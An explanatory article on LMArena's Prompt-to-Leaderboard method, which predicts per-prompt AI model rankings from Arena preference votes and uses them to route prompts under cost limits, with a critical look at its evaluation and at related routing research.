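# Prompt-to-Leaderboard (P2L): LMArena's method for ranking AI models prompt by prompt

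## What problem was Prompt-to-Leaderboard built to solve?

Prompt-to-Leaderboard (P2L) ranks AI language models separately for each prompt, the question or instruction that a person types. Most public rankings of chatbots give each model one score for everything it does. P2L takes the text of a prompt and predicts which models' answers people would prefer. The predictions come from a language model trained on votes from Arena, a public website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and pick the better one.

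Seven researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, made P2L: Evan Frick, Connor Chen, Joseph Tennyson, Tianle Li, Wei-Lin Chiang, Anastasios Angelopoulos and Ion Stoica. They posted the paper on the preprint server arXiv on 20 February 2025 and announced it six days later. In July, Frick, Chen and colleagues (2025) presented it at ICML, one of the main machine-learning conferences, under the longer title *Prompt-to-Leaderboard: Prompt-Adaptive LLM Evaluations*. Four of them (Li, Chiang, Angelopoulos and Stoica) also co-wrote the 2024 paper that introduced Arena, the leaderboard P2L is meant to improve on.

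### Arena and its votes

Arena began in spring 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a Berkeley project within the research collective LMSYS. In 2024 it moved to its own website, LMArena (LMSYS, *Announcing a New Site for Chatbot Arena*, 2024). Its founders turned it into a company in April 2025 and renamed it Arena in January 2026, when the company said it had outgrown the "LM".

Angelopoulos reported in *$100M in eight months* that Arena had more than 82 million votes and over 10 million monthly visitors in June 2026. Individuals use the site for free. Its income comes from AI Evaluations, a service that sells labs and businesses detailed analyses of how models perform with Arena's users. The service had reached $100 million in annualized revenue, according to Constantin (2026) in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*. Investors valued the company at $3.1 billion in October, according to HedgeCo.Net's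 *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

The voting procedure has hardly changed since *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) described it. A user types any prompt, and the site picks two models and shows their answers side by side without naming the models. The user can continue the conversation with both, then votes that A is better, B is better, the two are tied, or both are bad. The site reveals the names only after the vote. Users can also compare models they have chosen by name, but those votes don't affect the rankings, according to Arena's *FAQ*.

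Chiang and colleagues asked people to compare two answers rather than give marks out of ten, because strangers will not share a grading scale, but nearly anyone can say which of two answers they like better. They supplied no prompts, hoping to capture what people really use chatbots for. By January 2024 they had about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, with 77% of the votes on conversations in English. They threw out conversations that mentioned a model's or a company's name, since a voter who knows the name is no longer judging blind.

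Because Arena's users choose their own prompts, its votes reflect whatever mix of coding questions, homework, stories and idle tests they happen to bring.

### From votes to one ranking

To turn the votes into a ranking, Arena uses the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It gives each competitor a single score and derives the chance that one beats another from the difference between their scores:

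P(B beats A) = sigmoid(score of B − score of A), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Two models with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. As B's lead grows, its chance approaches 100% but never reaches it. These chances depend only on the differences between scores, so adding the same number to every score doesn't change them, and one model's score can be fixed at zero as a reference point.

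The scores come from fitting the formula to the votes. For any trial set of scores, the formula gives a probability to each recorded result, and the penalty for that vote is the negative logarithm of the probability. The penalty is about 0.1 if the winner had a 90% chance under those scores, and about 2.3 if it had a 10% chance. A computer adjusts the scores until the total penalty is as small as possible, which makes the recorded votes as probable as the formula allows. A tie counts as half a win and half a loss.

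Until December 2023, Arena instead used Elo ratings, the chess system, which adjusts both players' ratings after every game and so gives recent games more weight. This suits chess because players improve and decline. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) explained that Arena switched because most language models stay the same once released and it has the full record of every contest, so the order of the votes need not matter. The new method gave steadier ratings and more accurate margins of error.

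The global ranking comes from a single fit to all the votes, regardless of prompt. Arena publishes it on a scale borrowed from chess, in which a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1. Multiplying a score difference from the formula above by 400 / ln 10, or about 174, converts it to Arena points. A lead of d points corresponds to a win rate of 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

| Lead in Arena points | Odds | Expected win rate, leaving ties aside |
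|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 25 | 1.15 to 1 | 53.6% |
| 100 | 1.78 to 1 | 64.0% |
| 200 | 3.16 to 1 | 76.0% |
| 400 | 10 to 1 | 90.9% |

A ranked list can make these advantages look larger than they are. A model rated 25 points above another should win about 54 of 100 contests between them. In the table that LMSYS published in December 2023, GPT-4-Turbo ranked first with 1217 points and PPLX-7B-Online ranked last with 1016. Under the formula, PPLX-7B-Online would still win nearly one in four contests against GPT-4-Turbo. Some such wins come down to a voter's taste or to luck. Others may come from kinds of prompt on which the lower-ranked model is better, and a single score cannot distinguish these wins from the rest.

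### What averaging loses

Suppose model B beats model A 70% of the time on coding prompts but only 30% of the time on writing prompts. If half the prompts are about coding and half about writing, B wins 50% overall and the two models tie on the global ranking. A programmer and a novelist would both wrongly conclude from the tie that it doesn't matter which model they use. If coding prompts rise to 80% of the total, B wins 62% of all votes and moves about 85 points ahead, though neither model has changed.

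So the global ranking describes how models perform on the average Arena prompt, which is not what most people are asking. People disagree about how much a single ranking can mean under those conditions. Frick gave NVIDIA much the same reason for the project: "One model might excel at math but be average at writing."

Arena has separate leaderboards for broad areas such as web development and search, each fitted to the votes in that area. But the narrower the subject, the fewer votes there are to fit a ranking to. Frick and colleagues give the example of a company that wants a model to write SQL, the language programmers use to query databases, and so would like a leaderboard based only on SQL prompts. Such prompts make up 0.6% of what users submit, and a stable ranking takes some 3,000 to 5,000 votes. Dividing those figures by 0.006 gives roughly 500,000 to 830,000 votes across all subjects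 to get enough for SQL. Frick and colleagues put the total at about a million.

A stable ranking needs thousands of votes because most leads are small, and small leads are hard to tell from chance. A model with a 25-point lead over another wins 53.6% of their contests, and it takes about 750 votes on that pair before the 95% margin of error excludes 50%. A 100-point lead takes around 50 votes. The Bradley-Terry fit reduces the number of votes needed somewhat, since votes between A and C and between C and B also help estimate how A compares with B. Still, at SQL's share of the traffic, getting 750 SQL votes on one pair would mean showing that pair to users about 125,000 times.

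Since November 2025, Arena's leaderboard has shown a "rank spread" beside each model's rank, which is the range from the best to the worst place the model could hold given all the models' margins of error. A leaderboard fitted to too few votes would have spreads so wide that readers could learn very little from the order.

A shortage of votes is no longer much of an obstacle to ranking models on SQL alone, and perhaps was not a severe one even in 2025. Arena had passed 3 million votes by April of that year, and 0.6% of 3 million is 18,000. At 82 million votes, the same share would be nearly half a million. Both figures overstate the usable data, because the totals include votes on models that are no longer used, and the later total also includes votes on image and video generators. Every new model also starts with no votes. Still, someone willing to wait for enough votes could build an SQL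 ranking.

The approach fails for narrower categories. If the company cares about one particular database system, and one in twenty SQL prompts concerns it, the requirement rises to between 10 and 17 million votes. If it cares about one kind of task within that system, again one prompt in twenty, the requirement rises to between 200 and 330 million, several times more than Arena has ever collected. Someone would also have to think of each category in advance and sort the prompts into it.

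Counting votes fails altogether for a single prompt, because a typical prompt, in its exact wording, gets one vote on one pair of models. Fitting Bradley-Terry to that one vote gives a useless answer, because the penalty keeps falling as the winner's score rises, which makes the best-fitting lead infinite. The vote also contains no information about any other model. A proper ranking would require thousands of people to judge answers to the same prompt, which would presumably take too long to help the person who typed it.

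### Predicting the votes that nobody cast

P2L gets around the shortage of votes on individual prompts by training one language model on votes about all kinds of prompts, so that what it learns from one prompt carries over to similar ones. A new question about a database, for example, resembles thousands of earlier questions about databases and code. Given a new prompt, P2L outputs a score for each AI model, and the Bradley-Terry formula converts those scores into win rates, as it does for the global ranking. Because nobody has voted on that prompt, the resulting leaderboard is a forecast, and its accuracy depends on how well the trained model generalizes from votes on other prompts.

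Frick and colleagues claim that P2L's forecasts, if they are good, have four main uses. One is evaluating models for a particular task without collecting new votes. A company that wants a model for SQL could give P2L a set of SQL prompts and get a ranking for them. Another is routing, or sending each prompt to the model that P2L ranks highest for it. The researchers add in their plain-language summary for ICML that the choice of model can respect a cost limit, and NVIDIA gives the example of a user who sets a budget of $5 an hour. A router built on P2L took first place on Arena's leaderboard in January 2025, a month before *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* came out.

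"Prompt-to-Leaderboard" also proposes leaderboards for individual users or businesses. Someone's past prompts show what they use chatbots for, and combining P2L's predictions over those prompts would give a ranking weighted towards that work. A law firm and a game studio could then each have their own ranking without collecting thousands of votes.

The remaining use is diagnosing a model's strengths and weaknesses. By grouping predictions for a large set of prompts by topic, a developer could see where a model does better or worse than its overall rank suggests, even on topics without their own leaderboard. When the founders announced their company in April 2025, LMArena said it would add features including personal leaderboards to the site and support research including P2L.

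## How does P2L turn a prompt into a ranking, and how well does it predict votes?

P2L keeps the Bradley-Terry formula but makes each model's score a function of the prompt:

P(B beats A, given prompt z) = sigmoid(θ(z)_B − θ(z)_A)

For a prompt z, P2L outputs θ(z), a list of numbers called coefficients, one for each AI model. Sorting the models by coefficient gives the leaderboard for that prompt.

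Suppose someone asks for help with a coding bug, and P2L outputs coefficients of 1.0, 0.2 and −0.5 for models A, B and C. A's coefficient is 0.8 higher than B's, and sigmoid(0.8) is 0.69, so P2L predicts that people would prefer A's answer to B's 69% of the time. The same calculation gives A an 82% chance of beating C, and B a 67% chance. If the next prompt asks for a limerick, the coefficients might be 0.1, 0.3 and 0.9, which would rank C first and A last.

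The global ranking is the special case in which θ gives the same list for every prompt. P2L can therefore express anything the global ranking can, plus differences between prompts. But it can also learn differences that are only noise in the votes, so its predictions need to be tested on votes not used in training.

### A language model with a new last layer

The last layer of an ordinary language model, called the language head, outputs a probability for every word or word fragment that might come next in a text. To make a P2L model, Frick and colleagues took a language model that already followed instructions and replaced this layer with one that has a single output for each AI model on the leaderboard. They did this with six models of different sizes, from a SmolLM2 model with 135 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion.

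In the code that LMArena published with the smallest version, the language model condenses the prompt into a long list of numbers at the position of a special marker in the text. The new layer then calculates each AI model's coefficient as a constant plus a weighted sum of those numbers. Each AI model has its own constant and weights, but they all share the same list of numbers. If training on votes about two models improves how the system recognizes a hard database question, that also helps it predict results for the other models. If all the weights were zero, P2L would give every prompt the same ranking, based only on the constants.

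The new layer starts with random values, so the coefficients are meaningless at first. Training uses up to 1.5 million votes on 130 AI models. For each vote, P2L takes the prompt and outputs its coefficients, and the formula turns those of the two models being compared into a probability for the voter's choice. That probability sets the penalty, as in the fit for the global ranking. In the coding example, the penalty is 0.37 if A wins, the more likely result under P2L's coefficients, and 1.17 if B wins. After each batch of votes, the training procedure adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the penalties. It makes only one pass through the votes, which limits how much P2L can memorize individual results.

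P2L ranks AI models using only the prompt, before any of them has answered. A reward model, a more common kind of system that AI developers also train on human preferences, takes a prompt and one answer and scores that answer, with no information about which model wrote it. Ranking 130 AI models on a prompt with a reward model would mean generating and scoring 130 answers, while P2L produces the whole leaderboard in one step. However, P2L predicts how well a model usually does on that kind of prompt, so it can't detect when a good model has just given a bad answer.

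A reward model can also score answers from a newly released AI model, whereas P2L can't rank that model until someone collects votes on it and retrains the system. Until then, P2L's last layer has no output for the new model, and so no coefficient. Each P2L model comes with a file listing the AI models it can rank, and the list LMArena published with its January 2025 version doesn't include anything newer. According to NVIDIA, LMArena trained its best model in four days on NVIDIA's GB200 hardware. Retraining is therefore feasible for a company, but it is a recurring cost because new AI models appear every few weeks.

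The published code includes a function that freezes P2L's language model, which may make it possible to add a new model by fitting only that model's constant and weights. This would still require votes on the new model. Later papers on routers try to avoid full retraining by design. *LLMRank* (2025) criticizes methods that need it for each new model, and describes a router that needs only a set of capability scores and one extra set of weights. *Pretrain Once, Route Anywhere* (2026) presents RouteFM, which can include a new model after a few observations of its performance, with no retraining.

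### Ties and "both bad" votes

The basic Bradley-Terry model cannot represent Arena's "tie" and "both bad" votes. The global ranking counts a tie as half a win for each model, so two excellent answers would look the same as two useless ones.

Frick and colleagues first turn to a 1967 extension by the statisticians P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper, which adds a tie coefficient. A model's lead must now overcome this number before it counts:

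P(B is better) = sigmoid(θ_B − θ_A − tie coefficient)

The chance that A is better follows the same formula with A and B swapped, and the remaining probability is the chance of a tie. If two models have equal coefficients and the tie coefficient is 0.5, each wins about 38% of the time and they tie about 24% of the time. P2L also predicts the tie coefficient from the prompt, so it can learn, for example, that simple factual questions produce more ties than requests for poems.

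To handle the fourth kind of vote, the researchers devised what they call the grounded Rao-Kupper model. It uses φ, which is e raised to the power of a model's coefficient, and a tie parameter λ that is never below 1:

P(A is better) = φ_A / (φ_A + λφ_B + 1)

P(B is better) = φ_B / (φ_B + λφ_A + 1)

P(both bad) = 1 / (1 + φ_A + φ_B)

P(tie) = 1 minus the other three

The 1 in each denominator stands for an imaginary "bad" model with a coefficient of zero, since e⁰ = 1. A and B compete against this model as well as each other, and a win for it means the voter called both answers bad. If λ is 1, the first three probabilities add up to 100%, so there are no ties. A larger λ lowers both models' chances of winning and raises the chance of a tie by the same total amount.

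Here are the results for two pairs of models, with λ at 1.5. In both pairs, A's φ is twice B's.

| Vote | φ of 4 and 2 | φ of 0.4 and 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| A is better | 50.0% | 23.5% |
| B is better | 22.2% | 11.1% |
| Tie | 13.5% | 2.9% |
| Both bad | 14.3% | 62.5% |

The basic Bradley-Terry model treats these pairs the same, giving A a 67% chance of winning in each because A's coefficient is 0.69 above B's in both. The grounded model predicts that voters will reject both answers in one contest out of seven for the first pair and in five out of eight for the second.

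This makes the coefficients a rough measure of absolute quality. In the basic model, only the differences between coefficients matter, so a coefficient of 1.0 means nothing by itself. In the grounded model, the imaginary bad model stays at zero, so raising all the other coefficients makes "both bad" votes rarer. If two models both have a coefficient of 0, voters should call both answers bad a third of the time, compared with about 6% of the time if both have a coefficient of 2. A company could use this to spot prompts on which even the top-ranked model is likely to give a bad answer.

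It is only a rough measure because the zero point depends on the voters. A low coefficient could mean that the models are weak at the task, that the request was impossible, or that people who make such requests are hard to please. Voters also can't penalize errors they don't notice.

P2L is one case of a general method that Frick and colleagues call Prompt-to-Regression. A language model reads the prompt and outputs the coefficients of a simple statistical model, which then makes the prediction. With a different formula in the last step, the method could use other kinds of feedback and predict star ratings or how much a model's answer will cost.

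### Predicting held-out votes

To test P2L, Frick and colleagues set aside 41,507 votes on 34 well-used AI models. They measured loss, an average penalty per vote that is lower when predictions are better, and compared P2L with the global ranking and with a guess that gives every outcome the same probability.

The best version of P2L predicted votes better than the global ranking, and its margin was several times the global ranking's margin over the constant guess. Adding the prompt therefore improves predictions much more than the small gain that comes from knowing which two models are competing.

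The preprint charts the losses without printing their values, but the chart's scale shows their approximate size. Guessing 25% for each of the four possible votes gives a loss of 1.39. The lowest loss marked on the scale is 1.15, which corresponds to giving the actual vote a probability of about 32% on (geometric) average. So most votes are hard to predict even for the best P2L model, perhaps mostly because people's tastes differ. For the first pair in the table above, even a forecaster who knew the exact probabilities would have an average loss of 1.23.

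The scale also suggests that the test covered all four kinds of vote, since always guessing 50/50 between two outcomes would give a loss of 0.69. From the prompt alone, P2L can learn to recognize questions so hard that people will probably reject both answers, or so easy that they will probably call a tie. The global ranking has to give a pair of models the same chance of a tie or a "both bad" vote on every prompt. Some of P2L's advantage therefore probably comes from predicting how difficult a prompt is, which doesn't help in choosing between models. The overall loss doesn't show how much. Routing, where P2L picks a model and voters judge the answer, is a more direct test of whether it ranks models correctly.

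Repeated prompts may also have made the test slightly easier. Arena's *Analysis of prompt freshness and benchmark contamination* covered 355,575 contests between May and December 2024. It found that removing a user's same-day repeats raised the share of unique prompts from 65% to 80%. Unless the researchers kept these repeats together when they split the data, some held-out prompts would have had near-copies in the training set.

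P2L's predictions improved with more votes and with larger language models. The researchers describe this improvement in their abstract as a power law like the one for language models themselves, and they kept that claim in the ICML version. Under a power law, each doubling of the data cuts the avoidable part of the loss by the same fraction, so one could forecast how good P2L would be with ten times as many votes. However, the preprint's account of the experiments gives no fitted curve or exponent. The chart covers 250,000 to 1.5 million votes, fewer than three doublings, and many kinds of curve look alike over so short a range. The evidence does support the more modest claim in the researchers' plain-language summary, that performance "scales with both increasing data as well as increasing parameter count".

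### How far to trust one prompt's leaderboard

These results are averages over thousands of prompts, so they don't show whether P2L's leaderboard for a single prompt is right. Usually nobody can check, because a typical prompt gets one vote and Arena found that about 75% of each day's prompts were unlike any from earlier days. If P2L gives model A a 70% chance of beating model B and B wins, the forecast may still have been accurate. Popular test questions, such as how many r's there are in "strawberry", have been asked so often that one could probably compare P2L's leaderboard with one based on votes for that question, but they aren't typical prompts.

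Checking predictions in groups can hide large errors. Suppose A would beat B 90% of the time on half of a set of prompts and 50% of the time on the other half. A forecast of 70% for every prompt would match the total number of wins exactly but be wrong by 20 percentage points on each prompt. A forecaster that could tell the two halves apart would lower the loss from 0.61 to 0.51, so P2L's low loss is evidence that it picks up differences between prompts. But the loss is an average, so it can't be used to identify which leaderboards are accurate.

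Frick and colleagues also find it reassuring that P2L's combined predictions for many prompts in a category come close to the ranking from actual votes in that category. This is weaker evidence about single prompts, because combining predictions would cancel out random errors.

P2L reports no margin of error for a prompt's coefficients. The 69% in the coding example reflects differences in voters' tastes, but not the possibility that the true figure for that prompt is 55% or 80%. The output also looks the same when the prompt is unlike anything in the training data.

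Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai (2026), in *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification*, show how to quantify the uncertainty in rankings that vary with the prompt. They describe each prompt by a few measured features, such as its length or whether it involves code. A model's score is a constant plus a weighted sum of these features, and the scores go into the usual Bradley-Terry formula. They estimate the uncertainty in the weights by refitting them to resampled votes.

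The researchers next compare the models in pairs. They calculate a range for the difference between each pair's scores and treat the order as settled only if the range excludes zero. These settled comparisons limit each model's possible rank. If two of ten models are settled as better than model A and five as worse, A ranks between third and fifth. The ranges have to be wider than usual because ten models make 45 pairs, and about two ordinary 95% ranges would be expected to be wrong by chance.

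Rank intervals made by resampling the votes and re-ranking the models each time can be unreliable when models are equally good. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, tested a method of this kind on simulated data. Its intervals contained the true ranks 98% of the time when there were no ties, but only 66% of the time when there were. Intervals built from pairwise comparisons were reliable in both cases.

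Avelar Menendez and colleagues applied their method to ten popular models, using an Arena dataset of about 140,000 votes in which each prompt has tags such as "math" or "creative writing". They left out ties. For prompts with a single tag, most ranks were very uncertain. DeepSeek-R1 came first on problem solving, but its 95% interval ran from first to eighth. Only two of the 100 combinations of model and tag had an interval of a single rank. Grok-4 was first on prompts that ask for something specific, and Amazon's Nova Pro was last on creativity. Even these two results deserve some caution, because each interval has its own 5% chance of being wrong and readers will notice the most striking ones.

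Real prompts tend to have several tags, and the results for combinations of tags were sometimes much clearer. Grok-4 ranked last on a mix of tags representing complex coding tasks (interval 10 to 10) but first on a mix representing creative tasks (1 to 1). Qwen-Max ranked second on coding (1 to 3) and ninth on creative tasks (4 to 10). These results are good support for P2L's premise that the best model depends on the prompt. They also suggest that the order of models in much of a typical prompt-specific leaderboard can't be determined from the votes.

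The researchers' other experiment shows how a ranking without a margin of error can mislead. They took about 55,000 older Arena votes, picked five models and used only prompt length as a feature. Vicuna-7b, a small open model from 2023, came last on short prompts. But its estimated disadvantage shrank as prompts got longer, and past 455 tokens (a few hundred words) the formula ranked it first, ahead of two versions of GPT-4. It stayed first even for prompts too long for it to read. The mistake was visible in the confidence intervals, which from 240 tokens on put Vicuna-7b's rank almost anywhere from first to fifth. Beyond 1,127 tokens, the same was true of all five models.

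P2L doesn't assume that a model's score changes linearly with length, so it may well avoid this error. But if it makes a similar one, the user won't be able to tell from its output.

Both methods compute a constant plus a weighted sum, but P2L's last layer uses the language model's summary of the prompt in place of a few tags. In principle, someone could apply the same confidence calculation to that layer. There would be far more weights to estimate, and the result would ignore any uncertainty about the summary itself, which comes from a language model with up to 7 billion parameters. A more thorough check would be to train several P2L models on different samples of the votes and measure how much their leaderboards differ for a given prompt. That would be practical for the smallest version, but it would multiply the four days of training needed for LMArena's best one.

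## Does choosing a model for each prompt beat always using the best one?

A router can beat the best single model even if many of P2L's prompt-specific leaderboards are partly wrong. Without a cost limit, it uses only the top-ranked model on each leaderboard, and these picks only need to win more often, on average, than the best single model would. On Arena, P2L's routers have beaten the best single model by a small margin. There is much less evidence of a gain on questions with objectively correct answers.

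### The routing rule

With no limit on cost, the router sends each prompt to the model with the highest coefficient for that prompt. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that model has the best chance of winning against any opponent, so the best choice doesn't depend on which opponent it is compared with.

When the average cost per answer is limited, Frick and colleagues let the router pick a model at random, using probabilities that it calculates for each prompt. Suppose the limit is 4 cents, and one model costs 10 cents per answer and would win 70% of contests on a prompt, while another costs 1 cent and would win 55%. If the router uses the expensive model a third of the time, answers cost 4 cents on average and win 60% of contests, the most that any mix of the two models can win within the limit.

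In general, the router chooses a probability p for each model, given the models' win rates w and costs c:

maximize p₁w₁ + p₂w₂ + … while keeping p₁c₁ + p₂c₂ + … at or below the limit

Choosing the probabilities, which must add up to 1, is a linear program that standard software solves quickly. If the top-ranked model costs less than the limit, the router always uses it. Otherwise, it never needs to mix more than two models. The win rates depend on the opponents, which could be the single best model or a mixture of all the models. With three or more models available, a different set of opponents can change the best mix.

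A router's designer might want the highest win rate or the highest leaderboard score. Frick and colleagues prove in their Theorem 1 that, on any given prompt, both goals lead to the same choice of models. The reason is that a Bradley-Terry fit gives a competitor the score at which its predicted wins match its actual wins. For a router with score s, this means:

average over opponents of sigmoid(s − opponent's coefficient) = router's win rate

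The left side rises whenever s rises, so a higher win rate always means a higher score. The researchers can also use this equation to estimate a router's score before anyone votes on its answers. For example, a router expected to win 60% of contests against a single opponent should score about 70 Arena points higher than that opponent.

The theorem assumes that the Bradley-Terry formula describes people's preferences on each prompt, and Frick and colleagues warn that this assumption fails if those preferences are non-transitive. Suppose that on some prompt model A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70% of the time. If every pair were compared equally often, all three models would get the same coefficient, and the formula would predict a 50% win rate for each pair. A router using these coefficients would not favor A, even when the opponent was B.

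Errors in the coefficients are probably a bigger problem in practice. A router that takes the highest of 34 estimates will tend to pick models that P2L has overrated for that prompt, so its real win rate will be lower than predicted. Because P2L gives no margin of error, the router also can't distinguish a model that is clearly better from one whose estimate is high by chance.

### A budget for each prompt

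Frick and colleagues say the limit is on average cost, but their equations average only over the random choice of model for a single prompt. The published code works the same way. According to LMArena's *Prompt-to-Leaderboard (P2L)*, the guide to that code, users send a budget with each request. Someone with $5 an hour to spend would have to convert it into a limit per prompt, and money saved on an easy prompt could not be spent on a hard one.

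A budget averaged over all prompts could do better than a limit on each prompt. Suppose half the prompts in the earlier example are hard and half are easy. The expensive model wins 80% of contests on hard prompts and the cheap one wins 50%, while both win 60% on easy prompts. Their overall averages are still 70% and 55%. With a limit of 4 cents on every prompt, the router can use the expensive model for only a third of the hard prompts, and it wins 60% overall. If the 4 cents were an average, the router could use the cheap model for every easy prompt and the expensive one for two-thirds of the hard prompts, and it would win 65% overall.

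*Ensemble Routing for Prompt-Adaptive Cost-Aware LLM Inference* (Urso, Carlini and colleagues, 2026) describes PISA, a router that scores each model by a weighted sum of its predicted chance of answering correctly and its cheapness, then picks the model with the highest score. A more expensive model gets the prompt only if its predicted chance of answering correctly is high enough to offset the extra cost, and the operator adjusts the weight until total spending is acceptable. Across four collections of test questions, PISA had a better average trade-off between cost and performance than the four other routers in the comparison, which didn't include P2L.

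According to LMArena's guide, the method from Theorem 1 works only with the basic Bradley-Terry versions of P2L. The grounded Rao-Kupper versions, which also predict ties and "both bad" votes, use a simpler method that aims for the highest chance of an answer that isn't bad, a goal LMArena qualifies with "whatever that means exactly". The guide also recommends running each model with the settings Arena used, such as its hidden instructions and degree of randomness, because P2L learned from answers produced that way.

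### The live test

From 19 to 27 January 2025, Frick and colleagues entered four P2L routers on Arena as if they were ordinary models. The routers used versions of P2L with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. Each could send a prompt to any of 34 models, with no cost limit. Users cast 8,616 votes comparing the routers with Arena's public models.

All four routers beat Gemini-exp-1206, the best single model they could choose, which scored 1364. The 1.5B router did best, with 1389, and took first place on the leaderboard. LMArena's February announcement gave slightly different figures, a score of 1395 and a lead of 20 points.

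A 25-point lead means winning about 54 of 100 contests, so most users would hardly notice the difference. The router's advantage was larger when each system was judged by its score in its worst category of prompts. On that measure, the best router led the best single model by 51 points, or about 57 wins in 100.

The 1.5B router surprisingly won, even though the 7B version of P2L predicts votes better. Frick and colleagues attribute this to chance, which is plausible because each router got only about 2,150 votes if the votes were evenly divided, giving a margin of error of around 15 points. The winner's score is also probably an overestimate, since it is the highest of four noisy scores. The fact that all four routers beat Gemini is more convincing than the 25-point lead of one of them.

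The researchers tested their own router on their own platform. Voters couldn't see which system had written an answer, so they couldn't favor the router, but the researchers decided which routers to enter and for how long. P2L had also learned from earlier votes on the same site. The test is therefore a fair check on whether P2L can predict what Arena's users like, but a company whose customers have different tastes might gain less from using the router.

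The 7B router's choices varied a lot by subject. The table shows how often it picked six of the models in three of Arena's categories.

| Model | Math | Coding | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-exp-1206 | 14% | 30% | 37% |
| o1 | 31% | 18% | 2% |
| o1-preview | 20% | 8% | 2% |
| o1-mini | 15% | 28% | 0.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (experimental) | 11% | 7% | 22% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 1% | 2% | 16% |

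OpenAI's three o1 models, which reason at length before answering, received 65% of the math prompts but only 5% of the creative ones. A simple handwritten rule, such as sending math to o1 and stories to Gemini, could have captured much of this pattern. The live test compared the routers with single models but not with such a rule, so it is unclear how much of their lead came from using the details of each prompt and how much from using only its subject.

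### Cheaper answers and correct answers

To test the 7B router under cost limits, Frick and colleagues gave it seven models to choose from, ranging from the cheap Gemini 1.5 Flash to o1-mini and GPT-4o. They tried five limits between about 0.2 and 1.2 cents per prompt, and also no limit. The router got higher Arena scores than single models of similar cost. It also did so on creative writing prompts, where the single models' scores were quite different from their overall ones.

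This result is more useful than the 25-point lead because a company that already pays for an expensive model could save money without getting worse answers. But the researchers only estimated the costs, by multiplying each model's price per token (a word or word fragment) by the average length of its answers on Arena. If the router sends a model mostly difficult prompts, its answers may be longer than usual, and the real bill could exceed the limit.

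Another test used LiveBench, a set of 1,000 questions in areas such as math, coding and reasoning with objectively correct answers. P2L picked a model for each question from a smaller group. The 7B router scored 59.3 and the best single model 59.2, a difference of about one question in 1,000. Frick and colleagues write that even much smaller versions "match or exceed top static models", but the 1.5B router scored 58.4, below the best single model.

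On LiveBench, routing with P2L was about as good as always using the best model. This is mildly reassuring, because a system trained on people's preferences might have chosen models that write attractive but wrong answers, and it seems the 7B version mostly didn't. When the researchers set cost limits of $2 to $15 per million tokens, the router roughly matched or beat the best single model within each limit. It gained most when the limit allowed occasional use of an expensive model.

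Newer models have since replaced all of those in these tests.

### Arena's router today

In February 2026, Arena launched a router called Max, trained on more than 5 million votes. A version code-named "theta-hat" had scored 1500 on the site and ranked first overall and in every major category, including coding and math. Another version, "arcstride", also took response time into account. It scored 1495 and began its answers over 16 seconds sooner than the next-best model.

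By the usual formula, the faster version would win about 49 of 100 contests against the slower one, so the loss of quality is very small. Arena made a fast version the default for users who chat with one model at a time.

Arena's launch post doesn't mention P2L. Max's code name suggests a connection, since Frick and colleagues use θ̂ ("theta-hat") for P2L's trained function, but statisticians use that notation for many kinds of estimate. Max does the same job as P2L with the same kind of data, so it may well be descended from it. Max's results are evidence that routing trained on Arena votes can still work with newer models, but only indirect evidence about P2L itself.

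In May, Arena extended Max to images, search and web development. Max ranked above every model it could choose from in all areas except the two for image editing, where it came second. Some of its leads were tiny. On questions about images, Max was 3 points ahead of the best single model, equivalent to winning 50.4% of contests, though it was also more than 20 seconds faster. It sent 62% of those prompts to GPT-5.2 Chat, and Arena attributes a 12-point gain to Max's choices on the other 38%.

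These comparisons cover only the models that Max could use when Arena last trained it. A new model that is better at everything would beat Max until Arena added it. Arena is now a company and has a commercial interest in the results, because its own product competes on the leaderboard it runs.

The newest version, from October 2026, is for agents, which carry out tasks in many steps. According to Arena, it performs as well as the leading models and costs 37% less. Developers who use Arena's "auto" mode in their own software get an early version of Max. Arena's *Research Preview* warns them not to expect it to do equally well on all tasks.

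### When routing has room to help

Independent researchers have found less benefit from routing. In *LLMRouterBench*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested nine published routing methods and OpenRouter's commercial router on questions from 21 datasets, most of which test skills such as math, coding and factual knowledge. They didn't test P2L, but they did test RouteLLM, an earlier router that two of P2L's creators, Chiang and Stoica, helped develop using preference data.

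In one experiment, routers chose among 20 small models of similar size. Different models did best in different subjects, as P2L's creators would expect. But the four leading routers performed almost equally well, even though one of them, Avengers, only groups similar prompts and doesn't train a neural network. They also did nearly as well as a rule that uses the best model for each dataset. Li and colleagues infer that much of the benefit may come from telling apart broad subjects such as math and code. If that is also true of P2L, the simple rule about math and stories might provide much of the benefit of its router.

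The other experiment used 13 large models with very different prices. Several recent methods for choosing a model for each prompt, including OpenRouter, failed to beat the single model with the best average. They also didn't reliably save money without losing accuracy. This contrasts with P2L's cost test, but Frick and colleagues counted votes in that test, while Li and colleagues mostly checked whether answers were correct.

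All the routers fell far short of an "oracle" that picks a model with the correct answer whenever there is one. The hardest questions, about 12% of the test, were those that at most three of the 20 small models got right. On these, Avengers chose a model with the correct answer only 25% of the time. Part of this gap is probably impossible to close, because a model sometimes gets a hard question right by luck, and no router could predict that from the prompt.

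Lu, Kjorvezir and colleagues (2026), in *Routeability Before Routing*, ask whether a router can gain anything on a given set of questions. They collected the scores of 66 models on four sets: GPQA (graduate-level science), MMLU-Pro (many academic subjects), IFEval (following precise instructions) and Omni-MATH (competition math). They then trained a basic router to predict each model's score from a numerical summary of the prompt. In the table, 100% of the gap would mean matching the oracle, and a negative figure means doing worse than the best single model.

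| Question set | Best single model's score | Models tied for best on a typical prompt | Share of the gap closed by the router |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omni-MATH | 72% | 36% | 8% |
| GPQA | 80% | 55% | −14% |
| MMLU-Pro | 90% | 76% | −15% |
| IFEval | 95% | 88% | −32% |

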